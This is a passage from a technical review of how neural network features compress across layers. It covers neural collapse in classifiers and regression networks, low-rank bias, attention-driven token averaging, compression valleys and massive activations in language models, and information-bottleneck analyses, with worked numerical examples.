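Classifiers have a more specific reason to compress their features: the training loss rewards differences between classes and gives no reward for differences within them. If training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the last features approach a regular pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and named neural collapse. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, adapt its four conditions to earlier layers:

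1. The features of each class shrink to their class mean.
2. The class means are equally far from the overall mean and equally spread out around it. For $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them is $-1/(C-1)$.
3. The weights of the layer line up with the class means.
4. Assigning each input to the nearest class mean gives the same answer as the network.

Three class means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. Ten class means are about 96° apart, measured from the overall mean, and span nine dimensions with equal variance in each. The numerical rank, effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank of the centred features therefore all equal 9. The intrinsic dimension is 0 because only ten separate points remain.

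Rangamani and colleagues looked for this pattern in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets trained on four datasets of small images. They counted a layer as collapsed when differences within classes made up less than about 20% of the total variance. In networks whose last layer collapsed, several earlier layers did too, and the other three conditions roughly held in those layers. The class means were least regular in the earliest collapsed layers, especially in convolutional networks. In the collapsed layers of the fully connected networks and ResNets, the ten largest singular values of the weights were nearly equal and far larger than the rest.

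The stable rank of the features within classes rose with depth and then fell in the collapsed layers, much like the hump in intrinsic dimension.

Low-rank weights are not necessary in these layers. Rangamani and colleagues trained ten-layer networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with fixed weights in some of the upper layers. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not hurt accuracy, but fixing earlier layers did. Apart from the output layer, the fixed matrices had nearly full rank, because each essentially subtracted the average entry of its input from every entry. The network had apparently mostly separated the classes by layer 7.

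In *Are all layers created equal*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) studied larger ResNets and Swin transformers, which are transformers for images, on data up to the size of ImageNet. They measured the ratio of the spread within classes to the distance between class means. The ratio fell with depth in both kinds of network, and fastest in the last layers. In ResNets with 50 or more layers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it fell early, levelled off in the middle and fell again near the end. The extra middle layers added little accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 95.55% on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-152 reached 95.58%. This collapse was also slower on ImageNet than on the smaller datasets, so results from CIFAR-10 probably overstate how early it begins in large classifiers.

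### Whether full collapse is the best solution

Theorists often study collapse in a simplified model in which the lower part of the network can place the features of the training examples anywhere. Training adjusts these features and the weights of the $L$ layers above them, with weight decay on both. With one layer above the features, full neural collapse is the best solution. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) prove that it is not the best solution in ReLU networks with more layers and classes, because lower-rank solutions have a lower total loss.

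Their solution for ten classes assigns each class one of the ten pairs that five items can form. The class {1, 2} gets the vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), up to scale, so the class means span only five dimensions. The last hidden layer has one unit per class, with weight −1 on the two items in that class's pair and +1 on the other three. The unit for {1, 2} receives −2 from its own class, 0 from the six classes that share one item with it, and 2 from the three that share none. The ReLU changes the −2 to 0, which raises the linear rank of the class means from five to ten. The output layer can then give each class its own score.

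For $K$ classes, this solution needs a rank of only about $\sqrt{2K}$ in the middle layers, compared with $K$ for full collapse in their model. It is better than full collapse if there are at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes. It still shrinks every class to a single point, which Súkeník and colleagues prove remains optimal in the last layer, so the dispute is only about how the class means are arranged.

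*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) shows that full collapse also loses its advantage with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The layers above the free features are linear, so the earlier penalty formula applies with $L+1$ factors. The alternative to full collapse groups the classes into pairs and gives each class a score of 1 on its own output, −1 on its partner's and 0 on the others.

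For ten classes, full collapse has nine singular values of 1, while the paired arrangement has five of 2. A third arrangement spaces the classes evenly around a circle. This takes only two dimensions but leaves neighbouring classes close together, so the scores must be much larger. The table shows the penalty for each arrangement, apart from a common factor, when the correct score exceeds every other score by at least 1.

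| Layers above the free features | Full collapse (rank 9) | Pairs (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 7 | 9 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

Full collapse has the lowest loss with one layer, pairs have the lowest with two or three layers, and the circle has the lowest with seven. Garrod and Keating prove that, if weight decay is suitably weak, all but at most two singular values of the best solution become negligible as depth grows.

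Gradient descent nevertheless often ends in full collapse. Súkeník and colleagues found low-rank solutions mainly with strong weight decay, high learning rates and narrow layers. Weaker decay, lower learning rates and wide layers gave higher ranks, often with full collapse. Garrod and Keating's explanation is that when weight decay is weak, some fully collapsed solutions have no direction in which the loss curves downwards, so gradient descent can settle there. The set of such solutions also grows faster with width than the set of low-rank ones.

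Residual connections may change which solution is best. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, cite a 2025 proof by Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli that neural collapse is globally optimal in deep ResNets and transformers with weight decay. This is likely because residual connections carry every direction forward without using any weights. In a plain network, every layer needs weights to preserve each direction, so a higher rank increases the weight decay penalty at every layer.

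### Regression networks

In regression, a network predicts continuous quantities instead of classes, so it can't shrink its features to a few points without losing accuracy. Rangamani and Unal adapt the four conditions to this case. In a collapsed layer, nearly all the variance of the features lies in as many directions as the target has dimensions. The similarities between features also match those between targets, the features line up with the weights, and a linear map from the features predicts the target about as well as the whole network does.

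Collapsed layers appeared before the output in fully connected networks trained by imitation to control simulated robots, in a ResNet-18 that predicts steering and speed from driving images, and in a ResNet-34 that predicts age from photographs of faces. In the ResNet-34, one direction held most of the variance in these layers because age is a single number.

If the target has fewer independent dimensions than entries, the dimension of the late features matches the smaller number. One network predicted four measurements of the running time of the same computation. The four measurements vary almost entirely together, and the stable rank of the features in the collapsed layers matched that of the target. The same happened with an artificial ten-dimensional target of rank 2. This is good evidence that the task determines the linear dimension of the late features, since the width of the layers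 and the number of outputs would both allow a higher one.

The driving network collapsed with a weight decay of 0.005 but not with 0.0005 or less, though its errors were low in every case. Rangamani and Unal conclude that weight decay is necessary. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and greater depth can also cause collapse with little or no weight decay.

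Andriopoulos and colleagues also found that collapse can reduce the dimension of the features below that of the target. They applied TwoNN to the last features of networks trained on robot control. In one network for a simulated running robot, the target had six entries and an intrinsic dimension of 5.3, while the features had an intrinsic dimension of 3.6. In some networks with two or three outputs, the features lay close to a single curve that bent through the two- or three-dimensional space. A linear count of dimensions would miss this, as it does for a coil.

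The output layer is linear and can't restore the missing dimensions, so these networks can't fully reproduce the target. They had higher errors on new data than networks that had not collapsed. Strong weight decay alone could explain part of the difference, since Rangamani and Unal found that too much of it also raises the error on training data.

### Averaging in attention

Self-attention can reduce dimension in a way that does not depend on a low-rank weight matrix. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the text:

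$$X' = A\,X\,W_V.$$

The rows of $X$ are the token vectors and $W_V$ is a weight matrix. The entries of $A$ are positive and each row adds up to 1.

Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each attends to itself with weight 3/4 and to the other with weight 1/4. Their new values are 0.25 and 0.75, so the gap halves and the average stays 0.5. After ten such layers, the gap is about 0.001. If $W_V$ also doubles every value, the gap stays at 1 but the average doubles with each layer, so the tokens still become more alike relative to the size of their values.

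In real attention, the attention weights depend on the tokens, which makes the tokens converge faster. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) that the tokens in a network of pure self-attention approach a single vector doubly exponentially with depth. If the token vectors differ by a small amount $\delta$, the attention weights of two tokens differ by only about $\delta^2$. The vectors being averaged are also only $\delta$ apart, so the averages differ by about $\delta^3$. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.5 becomes 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. The constants grow with the network's weight matrices, so large weights can delay convergence, for example by making a token attend almost only to itself, so that its vector is barely averaged with the others.

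This collapse makes the tokens within one text alike. Different texts can still end up at different vectors, so a cloud with one point per text does not have to lose dimensions.

Residual connections remove the guarantee of collapse, because they add each token's original value to the attention output. In the two-token example, this gives 0.25 and 1.75. The gap grows from 1 to 1.5, but the average doubles from 0.5 to 1, so the tokens become somewhat more alike in relative terms. Subtracting the attention output instead gives −0.25 and 0.25. This halves the gap but reduces the average to 0, so the tokens become more distinct in relative terms. Training can produce either sign through $W_V$, so a transformer can use attention to make tokens more alike or more distinct.

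Layer normalisation can't separate tokens that have already become identical, because it processes each token's vector separately. Its position in the network still affects the effective rank, however. In Everett's networks, which contained no attention, the effective rank levelled off with depth when layer normalisation was placed where most current transformers place it. The collapse of pure attention therefore doesn't reliably predict how these transformers behave.

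## Whether the middle layers of language models expand or compress

Attention tends to make the features of tokens within one text more alike, but it can leave those of different texts far apart. Similarly, in trained language models, the intrinsic dimension of features measured across many texts usually peaks in the early or middle layers, while the effective rank measured across the tokens of a single text often drops sharply in much the same layers.

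### The peak across texts

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models with around seven billion parameters: OPT, Llama-3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each has 32 layers of 4,096 units. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a large mixture of sources). They represented each sequence by its last token's vector and applied the Gride estimator to batches of 10,000, usually comparing the distances from each point to its 32nd and 64th neighbours.

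The estimated dimensions were in the tens. In four of the models, the high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the output, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo. In Pythia, the main peak grew during training.

Schulte and Rügamer, who doubt that such estimates track the true dimension, found a similar rise and treat it as contradicting their theorem. But the theorem applies to the features of all tokens together, and the last token's vector is only part of these. Suppose every text ends in a full stop. Before the first layer, the last-token vectors are all identical, so the set of them has dimension zero. Attention then adds information from the earlier words, and the vectors spread out. The dimension of the last-token features can therefore rise even if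 no layer raises the dimension of all the tokens' features together.

The entropy of the features, a different measure, also rises with depth in Llama 3.2-1B. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) took the token at the same position in each of 262,144 texts. At every layer, it trained an autoencoder that turns each token's vector into a binary code, and used the codes to estimate the entropy. The paper attributes the rise to each layer adding context.

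### The link to abstract processing

Cheng and colleagues think the peak in dimension marks where a model has worked out the grammar and meaning of its input. They trained small neural networks to predict properties of sentences from each layer's features. Sentence length and the presence of particular words became harder to recover as the dimension rose. Within the peak, the networks were at or near their most accurate at detecting two swapped words, a word that makes no sense in context, or two clauses in the wrong order. In OPT, where the peak comes late, these changes came late too. This is the best evidence that the changes are linked to the peak, because it makes it less likely that both simply happen at a certain depth.

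They also compared layers by their nearest neighbours. For each text $i$, they found the nearest neighbour $j$ in layer $A$ and its rank $r^B_{ij}$ among the neighbours of $i$ in layer $B$. The information imbalance is

$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i}r^B_{ij},$$

or twice the average rank divided by the number of texts. With 10,000 texts, a value of 0.1 means that the nearest neighbour in $A$ is on average the 500th nearest in $B$. A value near 1 means that $A$ is no better than chance at predicting neighbours in $B$. The imbalance from the middle layers to the first layer was highest around the peak, so texts that were close together there had often been far apart at the input. The peak layers of different models, however, often had similar neighbours, with values below 0.1.

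Models with an earlier peak tended to predict the next token better (the rank correlation between the start of the peak and the prediction error was 0.65). This is weak evidence, because the 15 data points come from only five models, and three of the points come from OPT, which peaks late.

Accuracy on the grammar and meaning tasks mostly stayed high in later layers, after the dimension had peaked and fallen. A high dimension may therefore help a model extract abstract information, but the model doesn't need it to keep that information. Cheng and colleagues say establishing a causal link would require experiments that remove layers or restrict their dimension.

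### The valley within a text

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely the tokens of one text spread. They stacked the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and computed the entropy $H(X)$ of its squared singular values, after dividing each by their sum. This prompt entropy, as they call it, is the logarithm of the effective rank, except that they don't subtract the mean first. (They also state that the effective rank based on unsquared singular values is a lower bound on $e^H$. It is an upper bound, since squaring makes the shares less even.)

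In Pythia-410M, the prompt entropy fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the last layer. Later work calls this dip a compression valley. The valley deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models. In BERT, a transformer in which every token can attend to the whole text, the entropy stayed high across the layers. It varied less across the layers of Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent state instead of attention. An image transformer trained to predict the next patch also had a valley.

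Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next item causes the valley, because it leads the model to filter out detail in the middle layers. But Mamba is also trained to predict the next token, so this kind of training can't be the whole cause.

They also found that the best middle layer beat the last layer by an average of 2% to 16% on 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reported that layers of Llama3-8B with lower prompt entropy tended to perform better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.43).

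### Two clouds from the same layer

The peak and the valley can occur together because they describe different sets of points. Suppose a layer has three units, and we give the model four two-token texts that all start with the same token.

| | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| First token of every text | (1, 0, 0) | (100, 0, 0) |
| Last tokens of the four texts | (0, ±1, ±0.1) | (0, ±1, ±1) |
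| Effective rank of the four last tokens | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| Effective rank of the two tokens in each text | 2.00 | 1.002 |

Between the two layers, the effective rank nearly doubles across texts but halves within each text. The rank within each text falls because the first token's vector has become so long that it outweighs the other token's. The rank across texts compares only the last tokens, so it excludes the first token.

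A measure that uses one vector per text can still include the first token. Skean and colleagues also define a dataset entropy, which represents each text by the average of its tokens. In the middle layer of the example, these averages are (50, ±0.5, ±0.5). Without centring, their effective rank is again 1.002, even though the four texts differ along two directions.

### How one long vector lowers the entropy

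Real models do produce such long vectors, called massive activations, usually at the first token of a text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that these activations lower the prompt entropy.

Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token $x_0$ and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the others. The largest squared singular value of $X$, $\sigma_1^2$, is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all vectors $v$ of length 1. Choosing $v$ in the direction of the first token gives a lower bound:

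$$\sigma_1^2 \ge \frac{\|Xx_0\|^2}{\|x_0\|^2} = M+\alpha R.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The squared singular values add up to $M+R$, so with $c=M/R$ the largest share is at least

$$p = \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

The entropy is highest when the remaining singular values are all equal. If there are $r$ singular values in total, then

$$H(X)\le p\log\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log\frac{r-1}{1-p}.$$

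In a text of 101 tokens, the first token's squared norm might be 100 times the sum of the others' squared norms. If the others are perpendicular to it, $\alpha = 0$ and $p = 100/101$, or about 0.99. The first term of the bound is then 0.014 bits and the second is 0.132 bits, so the entropy is at most 0.146 bits and the effective rank is at most 1.11. The other 100 tokens alone could have an entropy of 6.64 bits and an effective rank of 100.

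If the other tokens all have the same length, the first token in this case is 100 times as long as each of them. The table shows the effective rank of the whole text for several lengths. In one column the 100 other tokens are perpendicular to each other, and in the other they are identical.

| Length of the first token relative to the others | Others perpendicular to one another | Others identical |
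|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 1.001 |

Once the first token's vector is 100 times as long as the other tokens' vectors, the effective rank is almost the same whether those other vectors span 100 directions or one.

### Massive activations in trained models

According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), massive activations come from a few early feedforward blocks. These blocks respond roughly quadratically to one particular direction, so a token whose vector lines up with that direction receives a very large output. The residual connections then carry the resulting large vector through the middle layers.

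Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the link between the first token's norm and entropy in Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-7B and Bloom-1.7B, using about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The entropy fell in the same layers where the first token's norm became much larger than those of the other tokens. Across the models, the correlation between layer-to-layer changes in the first token's norm and in the entropy was −0.9 ± 0.18. Because abrupt jumps dominate both sets of changes, this correlation mainly shows that the jumps happen in the same layers.

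Llama-3-8B was an outlier. The vector for its first token is very long in almost every layer, so there are few changes to correlate. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues got better evidence for this model by removing the output of the first layer's feedforward block for the first token only. That token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations develop in several stages, and the researchers had to intervene at every stage to eliminate the valley in entropy.

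Gemma-7B instead starts with long vectors for all tokens, and its early layers create the same imbalance by shortening every vector except the first. In the final layers of the models, the other vectors grow, and the ratio of the first vector's length to theirs drops from over 1,000 to under 10. As the table shows, this change in relative length can restore much of the effective rank without any vector changing direction.

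### What the valley reveals about the other tokens

The intervention in Llama-3-8B suggests that the other tokens have no deep valley of their own, but it doesn't show how widely they spread, because the scale of the plotted entropy is unclear. If the values of 0.4 to 0.5 are in bits, the effective rank is only 1.3 to 1.4, and the tokens share one dominant direction, which could simply be their mean. But the captions call the quantity normalised entropy. If it was divided by its maximum, the effective rank would be about 6 to 10 for 100 tokens. The intervention also changes everything the later layers compute, so it isn't equivalent to leaving the first token out of the measurement in an intact model.

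Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, used Gride, a measure of dimension that one long vector hardly affects. They applied it to the 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. The dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and two other estimators gave similar results. So even for the tokens of a single text, the dimension can peak or dip in the same layers depending on the measure.

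A very remote token is almost equally far from each of its nearest neighbours, so it adds almost nothing to the sum of log distance ratios that these estimators use. One such token among 1,024 would raise a TwoNN estimate by only about 0.1%. The peak in these estimates is therefore good evidence that the other tokens don't collapse together in the middle layers, although it doesn't show how evenly they spread over linear directions.

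Skean and colleagues' measurements within each layer also suggest that the first token causes the valley in entropy. Entropy dropped markedly only after the residual connections, while the outputs of the normalisation, attention and feedforward steps were only mildly compressed. They interpret this as residual connections filtering out noise. A simpler explanation is that the residual connections carry the first token's vector at its full length, while normalisation makes all the tokens' vectors about equally long. In most current models, the attention and feedforward blocks receive only the normalised vectors, so the valley greatly overstates any compression in their inputs.

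Prompt entropy still responds to the other tokens. As Skean and colleagues replaced more of a text's tokens with repeats of others from the same text, the entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-410M fell further.

A massive activation can also affect the other tokens through attention. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains that normalisation turns massive activations into nearly the same vector in every text, which gives these heads a fixed target. The first token usually contributes almost nothing to a head's output, so a head that gives it 90% of its attention adds only about a tenth of what it would add if it attended only to the other tokens.

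This reduces the averaging that makes tokens more alike. The massive activation that lowers the prompt entropy may therefore help keep the other tokens distinct. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also think that attention sinks prevent too much mixing, but they argue that the valley itself helps a model discard redundant information. As evidence, they point out that linear probes work best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where the entropy is low. But the probes might work best at those depths for some other reason. A better test would be to remove the massive activation and see whether the probes become less accurate.

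### Token covariance maps

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, looked for the valley in prompts that ask a model to choose between several answers. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, let $\tilde X$ be the matrix of token vectors after subtracting their mean. The token covariance map is

$$C=\frac1D\tilde X\tilde X^\top,$$

where $D$ is the number of units. Each entry shows how strongly two tokens vary together across the units, so the map can show how the question relates to each candidate answer. Its eigenvalues also give an effective rank.

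Eliasof computed these maps for 14 models and 12 benchmarks, a total of 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. In 99.97% of them, the effective rank was lowest at a layer between the first and the last. It then rose by about 23 on average. In an untrained Pythia model, the effective rank was nearly constant across layers, and the dip developed during training. Rewording the instructions or replacing a candidate answer didn't change which layer had the lowest effective rank.

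Massive activations would explain this well, since they also develop during training and appear at a fixed layer regardless of the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effective rank was lowest around layer 3 of 28, about 11% of the way through the network. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to intervene at layers 3 and 4 to remove the massive activation from the closely related Qwen2-7B. The match is only approximate, because Eliasof sampled nine depths in that comparison.

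Subtracting the mean doesn't remove the effect of a massive activation. In a prompt of 101 tokens, 99% of the first token's squared norm remains. Eliasof also tried dividing each token vector by its length after centring. The valley remained in 91% of cases, but this doesn't remove the effect either. If the first token has length 1,000 and the other 100 have length 1, all perpendicular to one another, the mean has a length of about 10. Subtracting it gives every ordinary token a large component pointing away from the first one. The ordinary tokens then have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and rescaling them doesn't change that. The maps confirm the valley in many models, but they don't show whether the other tokens compress, because none of Eliasof's controls leaves out the first token.

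The late rise in effective rank seems to involve more than a change in relative lengths. When Eliasof replaced the candidate answers with placeholders of similar length, the valley remained, but the covariance between the question and the answers rose less in the late layers.

Eliasof also tested whether the layers around the minimum matter for the model's choice. In one experiment, keeping only the strongest quarter of the map's directions lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points. This drop is hard to interpret because the strongest directions exclude the mean of the token vectors, so the experiment removed the mean as well as the weaker directions.

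In a second, more informative experiment, Eliasof replaced one candidate answer with another of the same length, ran the model on the changed prompt, and copied only the replacement's vectors into a run on the original prompt. Copying them around the layer of lowest effective rank switched the model's answer to the replacement in about 10% of cases (95% confidence interval 3% to 18%). Copying the vectors of an unrelated candidate raised the replacement's score much less. Even around this layer, an answer's vectors therefore hold information specific to that answer, which later layers use.

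## Whether low-dimensional features have lost information about the input

Features with a low effective dimension can still retain information about the input, as Eliasof's copying experiment shows. Researchers who disagree about whether networks discard information often measure it differently, and a layer can lose nearly all of it by one measure and none by another.

### Four questions about loss

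One can ask at least four questions about a layer's features:

1. Do two different inputs ever give exactly the same features? If they never do, the map from inputs to features is injective.
2. How many bits about the input survive a given amount of noise or rounding?
3. Can anyone rebuild the input from the features with reasonable effort?
4. Can a linear probe read a particular property of the input?

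The usual answer to the second question is the mutual information $I(X;T)$, the average number of bits that the features $T$ reveal about the input $X$. Take a Gaussian signal $X$ with variance 1, multiply it by $a$, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mutual information is then

$$I(X;T) = \tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The table compares $a = 1$ with $a = 0.001$.

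| | Signal multiplied by 1 | Signal multiplied by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits without noise or rounding | infinite | infinite |
| Bits with noise of 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.007 |
| Bits after rounding to the nearest 0.01 | 8.7 | 0.00001 |
| Variance that a linear decoder recovers despite noise of 0.01 | 99.99% | 1% |

Without noise, both maps are injective, and dividing by $a$ restores the signal exactly. With noise, the weaker signal has practically vanished.

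The formula also shows why effective rank is a poor guide to the number of bits. For Gaussian features with several independent directions, the total is the sum of the bits in each direction. With noise of variance 0.01 in each direction, the example cloud with eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 carries 19.6 bits. Raising the first eigenvalue to 80 lowers the effective rank from 3.67 to 1.51 but increases the information to 21.3 bits. Dividing the other four eigenvalues by 10 instead gives the same effective rank of 1.51 but reduces the information to 13.2 bits.

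Conversely, the information can fall while the dimension stays the same. In *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of 500-dimensional observations that shared four hidden variables and 2 bits of information. They looked for the smallest number of dimensions that preserves all the shared information. Adding noise to the observations reduced this information, but the inferred dimension stayed at four.

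### The case that networks learn by discarding information

A photograph contains a great deal that doesn't matter for its class, such as the lighting. If a network maps photographs that differ only in lighting to the same features, it doesn't have to learn the class separately for every kind of light. The information-bottleneck theory generalises this idea. It holds that a good layer minimises

$$I(T;X) - \beta\,I(T;Y),$$

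where $Y$ is the label and $\beta$ sets how much predicting the label matters compared with discarding the input.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that networks behave this way during training. Their network sorted the 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs into two classes. Its layers narrowed from 12 units to 2 and used the tanh activation function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To estimate the mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into.

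In the first phase of training, the layers gained information about both the input and the label, and in the second they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of training on small batches, and proposed that it explains why deep networks perform well on new data.

### The objections to the two-phase account

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the two phases and then replaced tanh with ReLU. The compression phase disappeared, but the ReLU networks still generalised well. Using a different estimator, the researchers found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits.

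The compression arises when large weights push tanh outputs into a few bins, which can happen even in a single unit. With a Gaussian input of variance 1 and a weight of 1, the unit's outputs spread over all 30 bins, and the information estimate is 4.9 bits. With a weight of 100, about 99% of the outputs land in the two outermost bins, and the estimate drops to 1.15 bits. But tanh is strictly increasing, so the exact output still determines the input at either weight. Training usually starts from small weights and enlarges them, which pushes tanh outputs towards -1 and 1. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so in the same model the estimate keeps rising with the weight.

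A network without noise is deterministic, so for continuous inputs the true mutual information between the input and the features is generally infinite, as in the first row of the table. Binning gives a finite estimate, but the bins are not part of the network. Two networks that compute the same function can also get different estimates. If one layer multiplies its input by 0.001 and the next multiplies by 1,000, the output is unchanged, but the features in between seem to carry almost no information if one assumes noise of 0.01.

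Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on all the data at once instead of on random batches. The compression was about the same, so the randomness of small batches is not its main cause. They did find some support for the theory's basic idea. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part, even while their total information about the input increased. This happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

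### Compression as clustering

Adding noise to the network itself can make the information finite without arbitrary bins. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that such networks are a reasonable stand-in for ordinary ones because, with noise of around 0.01 in a tanh network, they perform about as well and learn similar features.

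Goldfeld and colleagues found that features carry less information about the input when the features of inputs from the same class move closer together. Suppose a layer places 16 equally likely inputs, eight from each of two classes, at intervals of 0.1 along a line. With noise of 0.01, one can nearly always tell which input produced a given point, so the features carry about 4 bits. If training moves the inputs of each class to within 0.001 of one another and leaves the two classes far apart, the same noise leaves only the class recognisable, which is 1 bit, even though all 16 points are still distinct.

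Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimates of earlier studies measure the same clustering of features. This is the most convincing reading of those experiments, and it connects them to neural collapse, which leaves $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of information about the input when there are ten equally common classes. But they also found evidence that compression may not be what makes a network generalise.

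### Networks in which the information is finite

Binary networks avoid the problem of infinite information because each hidden unit outputs only 0 or 1. In these networks, a layer's mutual information with the input equals the entropy of the layer's output patterns, so one can estimate it by counting how often each pattern occurs. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 binary networks on the 12-bit task and on three collections of small images.

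Even this count is reliable only for small layers. With $N$ samples, the estimated entropy can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 samples. A layer of 20 independent fair bits has an entropy of 20 bits, so the estimate would miss about half the entropy. Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that 10,000 test images are enough for layers of up to ten units. Several earlier studies used far wider layers.

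The information fell during training in every group of experiments, and usually ended at least 25% below its highest value. In one network trained on handwritten digits, it ended just above 3.3 bits, so the layer had reduced nearly all test images to about ten patterns. Different inputs do produce the same output here, since ten binary units have only 1,024 possible outputs.

The link between information about the input and accuracy was inconsistent. Nothnagel and Geiger varied the weight decay and the random starting weights, and compared the final information with accuracy on held-out data. Of 19 combinations of dataset, design and layer, lower information went with significantly higher accuracy in four and with significantly lower accuracy in twelve. (Two of the twelve involve layers too wide for a reliable estimate.) The number of bits alone doesn't show why a layer lost information.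 As Nothnagel and Geiger point out, the layer may have discarded irrelevant detail, or the network may have underfitted, so that its features carry little information about the label.

### Local rank and compression

*Learning to Compress* ties the bottleneck theory directly to dimension. Its measure, local rank, is the average number of singular values of the Jacobian above a fixed cut-off. If the input and the target are jointly Gaussian, the best solution to the bottleneck problem is known exactly:

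$$T = A_\beta X + \text{noise}.$$

The rank of the matrix $A_\beta$ rises by one each time $\beta$ increases past a critical value, because adding another direction improves the objective only when the target has enough weight.

The paper tested this link with networks that add noise to a layer and are trained with an explicit penalty on the information that layer carries. On pairs of five-dimensional Gaussian variables, the local rank rose with $\beta$ in steps, as the theory predicts. It also rose with $\beta$ on images of handwritten digits and clothing, where no exact solution exists. Accuracy fell at the same time, which is odd if a higher $\beta$ gives more weight to the label.

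The paper suggests that ordinary networks, whose local rank falls late in training, compress information too. This is plausible assuming a fixed amount of noise, because a direction that shrinks below the cut-off then carries little information. Such compression would still not show that different inputs have the same features.

### How much of its input a layer passes on

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied the third question, reconstruction, one layer at a time in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. A convolutional layer computes its output at each position from a small patch of its input. For every convolutional layer in nine ImageNet networks, except those on skip connections, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the output at that position. They measured the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovered on new images.

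Among layers that take input from more than one position, this share was about 100% in the first layer and, in seven of the nine networks, fell to between 10% and 40% by the last. The best predictor of the share, ahead of depth, was the number of principal components needed to cover 98% of the patches' variance, divided by the number of output units. When this ratio was below 1, the decoder recovered nearly everything, even in deep layers.

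Four layers of ResNet-50 show the effect clearly. All four compute 128 outputs from patches of 1,152 numbers.

| Layer | Components needed per output unit | Variance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 52% |
| Second | 3.5 | 85% |
| Third | 6.8 | 52% |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 38% |

A layer whose input already has few dimensions can therefore pass on most of that input. In a VGG-16 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the last convolutional layer preserved 98% of the variance of its input, compared with 75% when the network was trained on 100 classes. The same gap appeared when Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that the gap comes from the layer's input rather than its trained weights.

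Training made little difference to how much of the input could be recovered. In 10 of 13 networks, the learned weights preserved less of the input than random weights did, but the average difference was mostly below five percentage points.

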